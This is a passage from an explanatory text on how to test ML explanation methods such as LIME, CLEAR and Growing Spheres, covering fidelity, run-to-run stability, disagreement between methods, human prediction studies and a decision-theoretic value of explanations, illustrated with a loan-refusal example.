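A surrogate can predict the same classes as the model and still give the wrong answer to a question such as "How much more would he have to earn?" White and d'Avila Garcez built a test around such questions as part of CLEAR, their explanation method.

For each feature, CLEAR changes that feature alone, step by step, until the classifier changes its verdict. It then works out from the surrogate's equation how large the change should have been. The fidelity error is the difference between the two:

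fidelity error = | estimated change − actual change |

In the example, a neural network predicted diabetes with a probability of 0.69. On the scaled data, glucose had to fall by 0.557 to bring the probability down to 0.5. The surrogate's estimate of this change was 0.512, an error of 0.045.

The refused applicant needs 0.275 more income to be approved. If LIME explains his probability of approval without bins, its surrogate gives an estimate of about 0.281, which is 0.006 too high. The default surrogate, which uses bins, never predicts an approval, so it gives no estimate. The test excludes years in job because no value of it in the bank's data would get him approved.

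White and d'Avila Garcez report the percentage of estimates with an error below 0.25, excluding changes that would take a feature outside its range in the training data. They ran LIME without bins, with 15,000 samples and several bandwidths.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, with boundary points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
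| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

For the last column, CLEAR added the actual boundary points to the surrogate's training data, with extra weight, so the test partly checks answers the surrogate was trained on. The middle column is therefore the fairer comparison with LIME. CLEAR also allows squared terms and interactions between features, which can make its equations harder to read.

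White and d'Avila Garcez accept that LIME wasn't designed for this test. They argue that the test is fair anyway, because a satisfactory explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. People do read LIME's weights this way, so the test seems reasonable even if you reject their argument.

The test also exposes errors that the usual measures miss. On the credit data, LIME's surrogates had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and put more than 94% of the test cases in the right class, but their probabilities were off by 8 percentage points on average, enough to move the estimated boundary a long way. In an experiment on the census data, CLEAR's surrogates had an adjusted R² of 0.97, but only 59% of their estimates had an error below 0.25.

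### Features known to matter

If the team knows which features a model uses, it can check whether they appear in the explanation. Nobody knows this for a real black box, so LIME's designers ran the test on two kinds of classifier that people can read directly, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees. They trained these on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to using at most ten words per review. They then measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in the explanation. LIME's recall was above 90% in every case. The greedy method did substantially worse on the trees, because removing one word at a time often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

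This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in such models, but recall measures very little else. Each explanation could list ten words and the classifier used at most ten, so if it used fewer, an explanation could include a few irrelevant words without lowering recall. Recall also doesn't depend on the size or sign of each weight. In the loan example, LIME lists all three features, so its recall would be 100% even if every sign were wrong.

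A bank could extend the idea by training a readable model on its own data, explaining it with the same settings, and checking the explanations against the model's feature weights as well as its feature names. It could also add a column of random numbers that the model ignores and count how often that column appears in the explanations.

### Repeated runs

Growing Spheres and LIME both rely on random points, so a second run may give a different explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that LIME's runs can even conflict, depending on the bandwidth. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but only hides the variation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) points out that people who see an explanation change cannot tell whether the method or the model is responsible.

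With 5,000 samples, LIME's weight for the refused applicant's years in job is −0.17, with a typical error of 0.04, so its sign is reliable. If the team used 500 samples to save money, the typical error would rise to about 0.13, and in roughly one run in ten his years in job would appear to count in his favour.

Visani and colleagues measure stability with two indices, each from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of listed features that two runs have in common, taken over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same weight overlap between two runs.

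The indices were tested on a model trained on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. Ten runs for one customer took about ten seconds on a laptop. With suitable settings, the explanations consistently gave the most weight to the customer's credit bureau score and recent unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen bandwidth and ridge penalty, each run gave a different explanation for the same customer.

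The weights can vary a lot between runs even when the second index is high. If the intervals are correct, those from two runs will overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. The team should therefore also report how much the weights vary.

Patel found that LIME was less consistent than KernelSHAP on the census data. The rank correlation between two runs for the same person was typically 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, where 1 means both runs ranked the features in the same order. The same three features usually ranked highest in both LIME runs, so an officer who reads only a short list might never notice the inconsistency. Someone who compares the sizes of the weights would see more variation.

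Patel also used these repeated runs as a baseline for other changes. When he rounded people's ages into bands before passing them to the model, LIME's weight for age changed in all six versions he tried. In four of them, though, the change was no larger than the difference between two runs on the original data, so the rounding may not have caused it.

LIME's explanations also depend on its settings and on the model being explained. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in the bandwidth could considerably alter LIME's weights for a random forest. An applicant near a bin edge can also get a different explanation after a tiny change in income. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME's explanations a stability score of 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another tree-based model. A bank that replaces its model therefore cannot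 assume that the earlier stability result still holds.

An explanation can be stable and still describe the model poorly. With five bins, LIME would give the refused applicant's debt ratio a weight close to zero every time, although the model relies on it heavily. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that linear surrogates were very stable but too simple, while more flexible ones fitted better but varied more between runs. *OptiLIME* (2020) handles this trade-off by looking for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough locally.

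Fidelity scores do not reveal instability either, so the team has to check both fidelity and stability. In Patel's experiment, the median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 however he rounded the ages, even when the weight for age changed by three times its normal variation between runs.

### When two methods disagree

Another common check is to explain the same prediction with a second method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They paid little attention to differences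 in the numbers, which they thought were not comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Five of them are easy to calculate for the refused applicant from the weights given by LIME (income −0.67, debt ratio −0.50, years in job −0.17) and KernelSHAP (−0.40, −0.15 and −0.20, in the same order).

| Measure | Result for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
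| Shared features among the top two | 1 of 2 |
| Features with the same rank | 1 of 3 |
| Features with the same sign | 3 of 3 |
| Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 |

The sixth measure counts features that match in both rank and sign, which is again one of three here.

The researchers applied the measures to six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was even stronger on German credit data, perhaps because it had 20 features instead of seven.

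They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement alone does not show that either method is wrong, since both sets of weights above describe the loan model correctly. Poyiadzi and colleagues trace many such conflicts to the different neighbourhoods that the methods sample. Patel suggests another reason why KernelSHAP and LIME respond differently to the same change. KernelSHAP's values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the prediction must change them, whereas in LIME the surrogate's constant can change instead.

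Comparing methods is most useful for getting the team to ask what each number means. If the methods give a feature opposite signs, the team can find out which is right by changing that feature and running the model again. Even methods that agree could both be wrong, because they may sample the same unrealistic cases.

### A faithful description of a mistake

None of these checks depends on whether the refused applicant would have repaid his loan. If he would have, the model was wrong to refuse him, yet an explanation that accurately describes its decision can still pass every check. The test for unjustified counterfactuals does use true outcomes, but only those of other people whom the model correctly approved.

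Fidelity still matters, because an unfaithful explanation can hide information the officer needs. Suppose the model refused this applicant because the bank's records included a debt he had already paid off, and his true debt ratio was 0.15. With the correct figure, his score would be 0.10 and the model would approve him. If a faithful explanation shows the officer that his debt ratio counted heavily against him, she has a reason to ask about his debts. She may not ask, but if she does, she may find the error. With LIME set to five bins, she would see a weight of about zero for the debt ratio and have no reason to ask.

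Someone might also hide a flaw on purpose. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a biased model can be made to look harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods generate unrealistic cases, and the model can behave differently on those than on real people. A surrogate could therefore fit such a model very well on LIME's samples without showing its bias, so the team should also measure fidelity on real applicants who resemble the one in question.

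## Testing whether people can predict the model

All the checks so far compare an explanation with the model, without involving a reader. Simulatability tests measure how well people can predict the model's output.

In the forward test, a person predicts the model's output on a new case. In the counterfactual test, they already know the output for a case and predict what it would be after a stated change. For example, the officer might have to predict the model's decision if the refused applicant earned 80,000 instead of 60,000 and nothing else changed. His score would rise from −1.10 to −0.30, so the model would still refuse him. If she had read the Growing Spheres answer, in which income rises by 0.17 and the other two features also change, she could easily think that an income rise of 0.20 was enough. If she had the model's weights and his original score, she could calculate the new score.

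Some researchers instead use Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which people have to come up with the change themselves. The success rates of the two versions are not comparable, because guessing gets about half the answers right when the question is "approve or refuse", but usually far fewer when people have to find a change that works.

### Running the tests fairly

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) set out four rules for these tests and say they were the first to follow all of them.

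Researchers should test people on different cases from the ones they explain, because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME shows the predicted probability, and a counterfactual that begins "the model would approve if" implies that the model refuses. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and testing.

The second is to measure how well people predict the model before and after they see explanations. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with true labels and predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. They could not look at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they saw each case with its true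 label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. That seems too strong, because nobody did both rounds without explanations, and seeing the same cases twice could help by itself. Practice probably did not add much, since some of the methods they tested barely improved predictions. Still, a bank that runs such a test should include a group that never sees an explanation.

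The third rule is to use equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong. Suppose the officer is right about 80% of borrowers, the model is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she ignores the model and guesses who will repay, she will match its output 74% of the time. If the model is wrong in half the test cases, the same strategy will match it only 50% of the time. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, and made sure that half of the altered cases kept their original prediction. A balanced test set is unlike the officer's real work, so her score does not estimate how often she would predict the model correctly there.

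The last rule is to make people answer every question. If they can skip questions, an explanation that applies to very few cases can look extremely accurate.

Other researchers deal with prior knowledge by hiding the meaning of the data. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) renamed their housing features F1 to F5 after participants in a trial relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates. This reduces the influence of prior beliefs on the results, but it also removes the knowledge an officer would need to notice that the model is wrong.

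### LIME's gain on tabular data

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The text model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The tabular model, a neural network, used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, and cases that satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction. The prototype method shows the most similar example from a set the model has learned. The study's Decision Boundary method is the closest to Growing Spheres. It samples altered versions of a case, keeps those in the other class, and picks the one with the fewest changed features. Unlike Growing Spheres, it also shows the changes one at a time, with the model's margin after each. The composite method combines the other four.

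Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the tabular model's output correctly about 71% of the time. The table shows how much they improved and their average rating, from 1 to 7, of whether the explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

| Method | Improvement on tabular data (percentage points) | 95% interval | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 | 2.4 to 20.1 | 5.36 |
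| Decision Boundary | 5.3 | −4.8 to 15.4 | 4.61 |
| Anchor | 5.0 | −3.6 to 13.6 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 1.7 | −8.4 to 11.8 | 4.20 |
| Composite | 0.3 | −10.0 to 10.6 | 5.10 |

LIME was the only method with a clear improvement on tabular data. On text, no method clearly helped, and LIME added just 1 point. The result for Decision Boundary is compatible with a large benefit or a small harm, so it is weak evidence of how Growing Spheres would do.

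The evidence for LIME is weaker than one would expect from 179 responses on tabular data. The average participant gave about 55 responses per method and dataset, so these probably came from three or four people. The researchers' method of calculating the intervals allows for differences between people, but it is unreliable with so few. They also made ten such comparisons, so even if no method had any effect, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result as strong as LIME's. The researchers themselves advise caution about the results.

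The 11.3-point figure also combines the forward and counterfactual tests. When Hase and Bansal separated the tests but combined text with tabular data, LIME's improvement was 5.7 points on the forward test and 5.3 on the counterfactual test, and neither was clearly different from zero.

Their participants also saw the surrogate's constant, the sum of the weights and the predicted output alongside the weights of LIME's five chosen features. The officer needed this information to work out whether 80,000 a year would be enough, so a bank that displays only the weights should not expect the same benefit.

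### Rules, weights and memory

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 340 participants. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible, and called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not use prior knowledge. One group saw the weights of a linear model, another saw a decision tree, and a third saw a mixture. Each person did 40 forward trials and 40 counterfactual trials, some with the explanation in view and some without.

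With the tree in view, people predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% when they had to remember the tree. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which the researchers attributed to weights being easier to internalise. That fits the wine data, where people who had learned from weights did better from memory (72.3%) than those who had learned from the tree. On the mushrooms, though, people scored only 65.6% even with the weights in view, so their accuracy had little room to fall when the weights were hidden.

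In the counterfactual trials, participants had to change the model's prediction by changing one feature as little as possible. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. On the mushroom data, the difference was not significant. People who had seen the tree made smaller changes, probably because they remembered its exact thresholds and moved just past them. But the tree only approximated the model, so its thresholds didn't exactly match the model's boundary. Simulated users who moved further past the explanation's boundary succeeded more often.

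The weights and trees described the whole model, so they were the same for every case. LIME's weights can change from one applicant to the next, which makes them harder to memorise. The experiment also lacked a group that never saw an explanation. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so the results describe the half or so of volunteers who could already read the explanations.

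### Cases near the boundary

In an earlier round of interviews by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, one student who was adding up weighted features said it was hard to decide when the total was close to zero. To see why, suppose the loan officer knows the model's weights but reads each feature off a chart with a typical error of 0.05. Her estimate of the score would typically be off by about 0.25. She would almost never mispredict the decision for the refused applicant, whose score is −1.10, but she would be wrong about four times in ten for someone with a score of −0.05. So a test with many borderline cases will make any explanation look less useful.

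Jalali and colleagues tested this by comparing LIME and SHAP. Their 46 participants worked in machine learning or data science, but most had no experience with explanation methods. The model put homes into three price classes. Participants studied three explained homes, then answered questions about how particular features affected the prediction for two others, one far from the decision boundary and one near it. SHAP users' average score fell from 8.18 for the far home to 5.55 for the near one. LIME users averaged 5.42 for the far home and 6.0 for the near one, not a significant difference.

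The study used only one home near the boundary and one far from it, and the two may have differed in other ways, so the results don't show that LIME works better near the boundary. LIME users also did worse than SHAP users on the far home, so their performance had less room to drop on the near one. The questions tested whether people could read feature effects, which is only part of predicting the model.

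In a later task, participants did have to predict the model's output. They saw an explanation of one home from each class, then made predictions for two new homes, both of which the model had misclassified. Next, they saw explanations of further homes near the boundary, including counterfactual and misclassified examples, and answered the same questions again.

| | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
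|---|---|---|
| LIME users | 20 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| SHAP users | 15 of 44 | 23 of 44 |

With three classes, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the first set of explanations had taught people very little about these homes. The improvement afterwards is large, but participants had already seen the questions, and there was no comparison group without the extra examples. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the counterfactuals from that of the misclassified examples. Seeing misclassified homes may have alerted people that the model makes mistakes, which was useful because both answers depended on the model making a mistake.

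Jalali and colleagues recommend adding counterfactuals and borderline cases to explanations. That seems sensible, and their results give some support for showing LIME and a counterfactual together. But people who saw four kinds of explanation at once in Hase and Bansal's composite method hardly improved on tabular data, which suggests that explanations shouldn't include too much.

Many LIME users commented that they were confused because the same feature appeared with different ranges for two homes in the same class, such as "below 0.26" for one and "0.26 to 0.36" for the other. These ranges are the bins described earlier. Anyone who uses default LIME should explain them to readers first.

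### Learning from many counterfactuals

An officer who handles applications every day will see hundreds of counterfactuals, so a short test may underestimate what she could learn. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) studies repeated learning with an online game. Players choose which plants to feed a pack of aliens, without knowing which plants or combinations are nutritious. The pack grows or shrinks after each choice. At regular intervals, some players see their past choices next to counterfactuals, which are choices that would have had a better result. The others get no explanation.

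Players who saw counterfactuals did better at the game and rated the explanations as more usable. This is good evidence that beginners can learn from counterfactuals if they see them repeatedly and can act on them in between. The experiment had a separate group without explanations, unlike Hase and Bansal's experiment and the comparisons of LIME with SHAP and of rules with weights. But the game suits counterfactuals unusually well, because each one shows the player a better choice, whereas the officer's counterfactual shows her a different applicant from the one she has to decide about.

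Kuhl and colleagues also mention a second experiment with the game, in which making the counterfactuals more plausible may have made them less useful. A bank therefore cannot assume that plausibility helps people learn, even if it is reasonable to want.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Kuhl and colleagues describe a study by Warren and colleagues (2022) of a simulated system that judged whether people were under the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants who saw counterfactual or causal explanations predicted its judgments better than those who saw none, but counterfactuals had only a small advantage over causal explanations. Dai and colleagues (2022) found similar performance with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions. Röber and colleagues' participants did not get better at predicting the model.

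Letting people control the counterfactuals might help them learn more. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested this in a lab with 64 students. Participants spent 30 minutes exploring a random forest with five unnamed features, three of which affected its output. They could choose among ten cases and generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. In one group the search settings were fixed, in another they varied at random, and in the third participants chose which features the search should change or leave alone. Many earlier comparisons had given interactive groups more information as well as more control, so the researchers tried to keep the information equal across groups.

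| | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| "I understand how the algorithm works" (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The understanding score combined answers to questions about which features mattered, what the model would predict and which change would reverse a prediction. It did not differ significantly between the groups, although people with control explored more than those with fixed settings. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one point. Control did have a drawback, since the participants who had it were the most frustrated and reported the highest mental demand. A bank should have some evidence that its officers will learn more from sliders before building them.

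### How correct the explanation has to be

The previous section relied on the assumption that a more faithful explanation is worth having. Baer and colleagues tested whether greater fidelity makes the model easier to predict. They generated charts of artificial time series, each with a class-determining peak or dip hidden among random movements of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the chart meant to explain the decision. In the fully correct condition, the whole highlight was in the right place. In the other conditions, the researchers moved it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

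This design avoids giving the answer away. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks belonged to one class and dips to the other. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 charts with feedback, and then predicted 20 more without it.

| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
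|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People's accuracy clearly fell when fidelity dropped from 100% to 70%, but the change from 70% to 55% fidelity made a negligible difference. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% fidelity could be zero or more than 10 points, so the experiment does not show whether a small loss of fidelity matters.

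The averages also don't show that fully correct explanations helped only some people. With these explanations, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, while many others stayed close to chance. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right.

These percentages measure how much of the heatmap was in the right place, so a bank cannot use them as thresholds for LIME's R² or LocalFid. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study did not test whether a misplaced heatmap was worse than none. It may have been, because it drew attention to the wrong part of the chart.

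### What people say they understand

People's answers about whether they understand the model are a poor guide to how well they can predict it, so they can't replace a test, even though they are much easier to collect. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the composite method had the second-highest rating on tabular data but the smallest improvement in accuracy. They estimated that an increase in someone's rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the tabular counterfactual test, a range that allows for a modest link between ratings and accuracy.

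Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of their participants which of the two homes had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, but none of them had answered the questions about the second correctly. Confidence matched scores fairly well among SHAP users but not among LIME users. In Kölmel and colleagues' study, people with fixed settings rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher than people who controlled the search did, but they did not score significantly higher.

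Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy when explanations were fully correct, and mostly unrelated otherwise. This is a problem for using ratings as a check, because they were least informative when the explanation was wrong. In the 55% group, more than a third of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

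One reason may be that people judge an explanation by how easy it is to follow. Kölmel and colleagues suggest another, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

Asking people to describe the rule is better than asking for a rating, but it doesn't measure the same thing as asking them to predict the model. Of the 23 people who did well with Baer and colleagues' fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned a pattern they couldn't put into words. Others may have had a wrong theory that happened to work on these charts but could fail on different ones.

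### From predicting to deciding

In her daily work, the officer sees the model's output on her screen, so she doesn't need to predict it. If she could predict it perfectly and always followed it, she would make the same mistakes as the model. To do better than the model, she has to know which predictions to reject, and a simulatability test doesn't measure whether she does.

There is some evidence that people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at using it. Kuhl and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people found it easier to predict a clear model with few features. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing its mistakes.

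The officer also does not need to be able to predict the model to correct it. In the earlier example, the bank's records included a debt that the refused applicant had already paid off. An explanation that made her ask about his debts could help her find that error, even if she would do no better than chance on a forward test.

Baer and colleagues, by contrast, call predicting the model a minimal requirement, and argue that explanations that fail to support it in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument is convincing for people who have only the explanation to go on, as their participants did. But the officer also has the applicant's file and her lending experience, so an explanation may only need to point her to the right line in the file.

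Their experiment could not test whether people can predict the model, because the simulated AI was always right, so anyone who predicted it correctly had also classified the chart correctly. They suggest that future experiments vary the AI's accuracy and the explanation's correctness separately, which would show whether people notice when an explanation faithfully reports a bad reason.

### Who should use the test

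Simulatability tests are cheap to run because the model's own predictions are the right answers. The bank can ask about any applicant, even an invented one, without knowing whether that applicant would have repaid. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3, or £600 for all 200, and half finished in little more than 12 minutes.

The test is most useful when the person's job is to predict the model. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the model refuses applicants with short job histories even when they earn a lot. She cannot check every possible applicant, so she has to generalise from the explanations she has seen, and a forward test measures how well she does that. The test cases should come from the groups she is auditing, with enough of them near the decision boundary, because she could score well on average and still be wrong about those applicants.

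The counterfactual test also suits applicants, because its questions resemble the ones they have. An applicant thinking of changing jobs, for example, wants to know what the model would do if his income rose and his years in the job fell to zero.

Testing whether loan officers can predict the model can help a bank find out why an explanation isn't working. If officers still can't predict the model after seeing a hundred explanations, the bank was probably wrong to hope that explanations would teach them how it behaves. Even if officers can predict it, the bank still has to find out whether they make better loans.

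## Estimating how much an explanation could improve a decision

Before a bank pays for a study of its loan officers, it can estimate whether any explanation could usefully improve their decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use decision theory to do this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it raises the expected quality of decisions, so fidelity and clarity matter only if they help raise it.

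### The best possible decisions

The framework starts from a decision problem. The state is the unknown fact that the decision depends on, such as whether the applicant will repay. The actions are the available choices, here to approve or refuse. The payoff assigns a number to each combination of action and state. A signal is any information the decision-maker has when she chooses, such as the applicant's features, the model's prediction or an explanation.

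Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two groups of equal size, and the features show which group each applicant belongs to. 5% of the safe group and 55% of the risky group default. A repaid loan pays 1, a default pays 0, and a refusal pays 0.6 because the bank can use the money elsewhere. Approving an applicant is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above 60%.

Guo and colleagues write R for the best expected payoff that anyone could achieve with a given signal V:

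R(V) = Σ p(v) × maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]

For each value v of the signal, an ideal reasoner calculates the expected payoff u of every action a and picks the action with the highest. R is the average of these highest expected payoffs, weighted by how often each value occurs. The ideal reasoner knows the exact joint distribution of signals and states, so nobody with the same signals can do better on average.

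Without any signal, the ideal reasoner knows only that 30% of applicants default. Approving everyone yields 0.700, which beats the 0.600 from refusing everyone. With the features, the reasoner approves the safe group, averaging 0.95, and refuses the risky group, averaging 0.60, for 0.775 overall. Guo and colleagues call the difference of 0.075 the theoretic value of explanation.

This number measures how much the features could improve this decision, so it would be the same for LIME, Growing Spheres or any other method. That makes its name a little misleading. The model's prediction may already provide some or all of that improvement. If the model rejected exactly the risky group, an officer who always followed it would get 0.775 without reading any explanation.

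### What the officer leaves unused

Now suppose an officer, working without explanations, approves 90% of the safe group and 10% of the risky group. Her average payoff is 0.750.

Guo and colleagues measure how much information her decisions contain by imagining an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions. In the example, 90% of the people she approves would repay, compared with 50% of those she refuses. The reasoner can do no better than copy her, so R for her decisions is also 0.750. The human-complementary value is the gap between this and the 0.775 available from the features, so any explanation can add at most 0.025.

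The ideal reasoner would decide differently from some officers. An overcautious officer who approves half of the safe group and nobody else earns 0.6875. About 62% of the people she refuses would repay, so the reasoner would approve them too and earn 0.700. Her human-complementary value is 0.075, but she could improve by 0.0875. She could get part of that improvement without any information about individual applicants, by approving everyone.

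The framework also separates what an explanation conveys by itself from what it might help people see in the features. Suppose the bank shows a warning for 80% of the risky group and 20% of the safe group, and the warning's errors are unrelated to the first officer's.

| What the ideal reasoner sees | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 0.7000 |
| The warning | 0.7250 |
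| The officer's decision | 0.7500 |
| The officer's decision and the warning | 0.7505 |
| The features | 0.7750 |

The warning alone is worth 0.025, a third of the theoretic value. It adds only 0.0005 once the reasoner has the officer's decisions, because it mostly repeats what the officer already knows. It could still help her more than that if it made her look at the features again.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. They compared LIME and SHAP with two kinds of example, the most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar patient with a different prediction. By themselves, the examples contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP, but none of the four added much to the human decisions. This is weak evidence about doctors, since the "human" decisions came from a rule-based program applied to radiology reports. The examples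 were also real patients, so the result may not carry over to Growing Spheres.

A bank could use such estimates to decide what to explain. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to draw attention to information the model uses but people neglect.

The last quantity, the behavioural value, is the actual change in people's average payoff when they get the explanation. The bank can measure it only by experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people's decisions without the explanation are bad enough. An officer who refuses everyone earns 0.600, so learning to use the features perfectly would gain her 0.175. But simply telling her that 70% of applicants repay would gain her 0.100 of that.

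### Payoffs and past records

These estimates depend heavily on the payoffs. In the loan example, changing only the payoff for a refusal gives:

| Payoff for a refusal | Without the features | With the features | Theoretic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.075 |

At 0.4, even the risky group is worth approving, so knowing an applicant's group never changes the decision. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest taking the lowest value over all the thresholds at which a decision-maker might switch from one action to the other. That value is zero in this example, which isn't much help. A bank would do better to choose a realistic range of payoffs first.

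The bank also has to estimate how applicants' features relate to repayment. If every past applicant has a different combination of income, debt ratio and years in job, a reasoner that learns from those records can match each combination to one known outcome and will seem to predict perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases. They accept a grouping only if the reasoner does nearly as well on new cases as on the ones it learned from.

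The result is the best payoff possible with the grouped data. People who see the full details could in principle do better, so Guo and colleagues recommend that studies also show participants the grouped version. In lending, outcomes for refused applicants are missing, which also makes these estimates less certain.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Proposition 1 in Guo and colleagues' paper states that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction:

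R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing the true state, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision. An explanation method works from the features and the prediction, so adding its output to them cannot help the reasoner distinguish applicants who will repay from those who won't. The explanation can't hurt either, because the reasoner can ignore it.

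By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for a reasoner who has all the features the model uses. The proof does not cover the random points that Growing Spheres and LIME draw, but the conclusion still holds because the draws do not depend on whether the applicant repays.

An explanation can help only people who do not make full use of the information they have. Guo and colleagues describe some ways people fail to do so. A misinformed person gets a blurred version of the features, and an explanation may make the same information easier to get. A misoptimising person has the right beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action. An explanation could help her judge whether the prediction is correct, and so how much weight to give it.

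The officer who earns 0.750 may misjudge which group an applicant belongs to one time in ten, or she may always know the group but make the wrong choice one time in ten. Her record would look the same either way. A list of LIME's weights might help if she misjudges groups, while a second look before she confirms each decision might be enough if she chooses carelessly.

Unlike any real officer, the ideal reasoner also knows exactly how features relate to repayment. A new officer might see that some applicants have short job histories but not know whether they default more or less often than the others. With no reason to treat the groups differently, she approves everyone and earns 0.700. If she then sees that a short history counts strongly against applicants in the model, and trusts that the model learned this correctly from past loans, she can identify the risky group and earn 0.775.

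The explanation gives her evidence about lending, because the model learned from records she has never seen. She might learn the same thing from the predictions if she notices that the model keeps refusing people with short histories. She also needs some reason to trust the model. Guo and colleagues note that, for someone who knows nothing about lending or the model's record, an explanation could help only by giving direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

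Proposition 1 still holds when the officer has private information, but the features alone no longer set the limit on what she can achieve. Suppose a fifth of the risky group have signed contracts for better jobs, and she knows who they are. Those applicants repay 85% of the time and the rest of the group 35%, so the group's overall rate is still 45%. An officer who approves the safe group and the applicants with contracts earns 0.800, more than the 0.775 that seemed to be the maximum.

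Guo and colleagues propose a test for such private information. If an ideal reasoner does better with the features and the officer's decisions than with the features alone, her decisions must contain information that the features lack, and the higher figure becomes the new limit. But the test can detect only the private information she already acts on. If the contracts are in her files and she overlooks them, the test will miss them, even though an explanation that mentions income might prompt her to check.

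An explanation might also prompt her to find new information, as with the debt the applicant had already paid off. The framework treats the available signals as fixed, so its estimates leave out anything she would learn by asking. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops a related framework but leaves it to future work to test its explanations in settings with private information.

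### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

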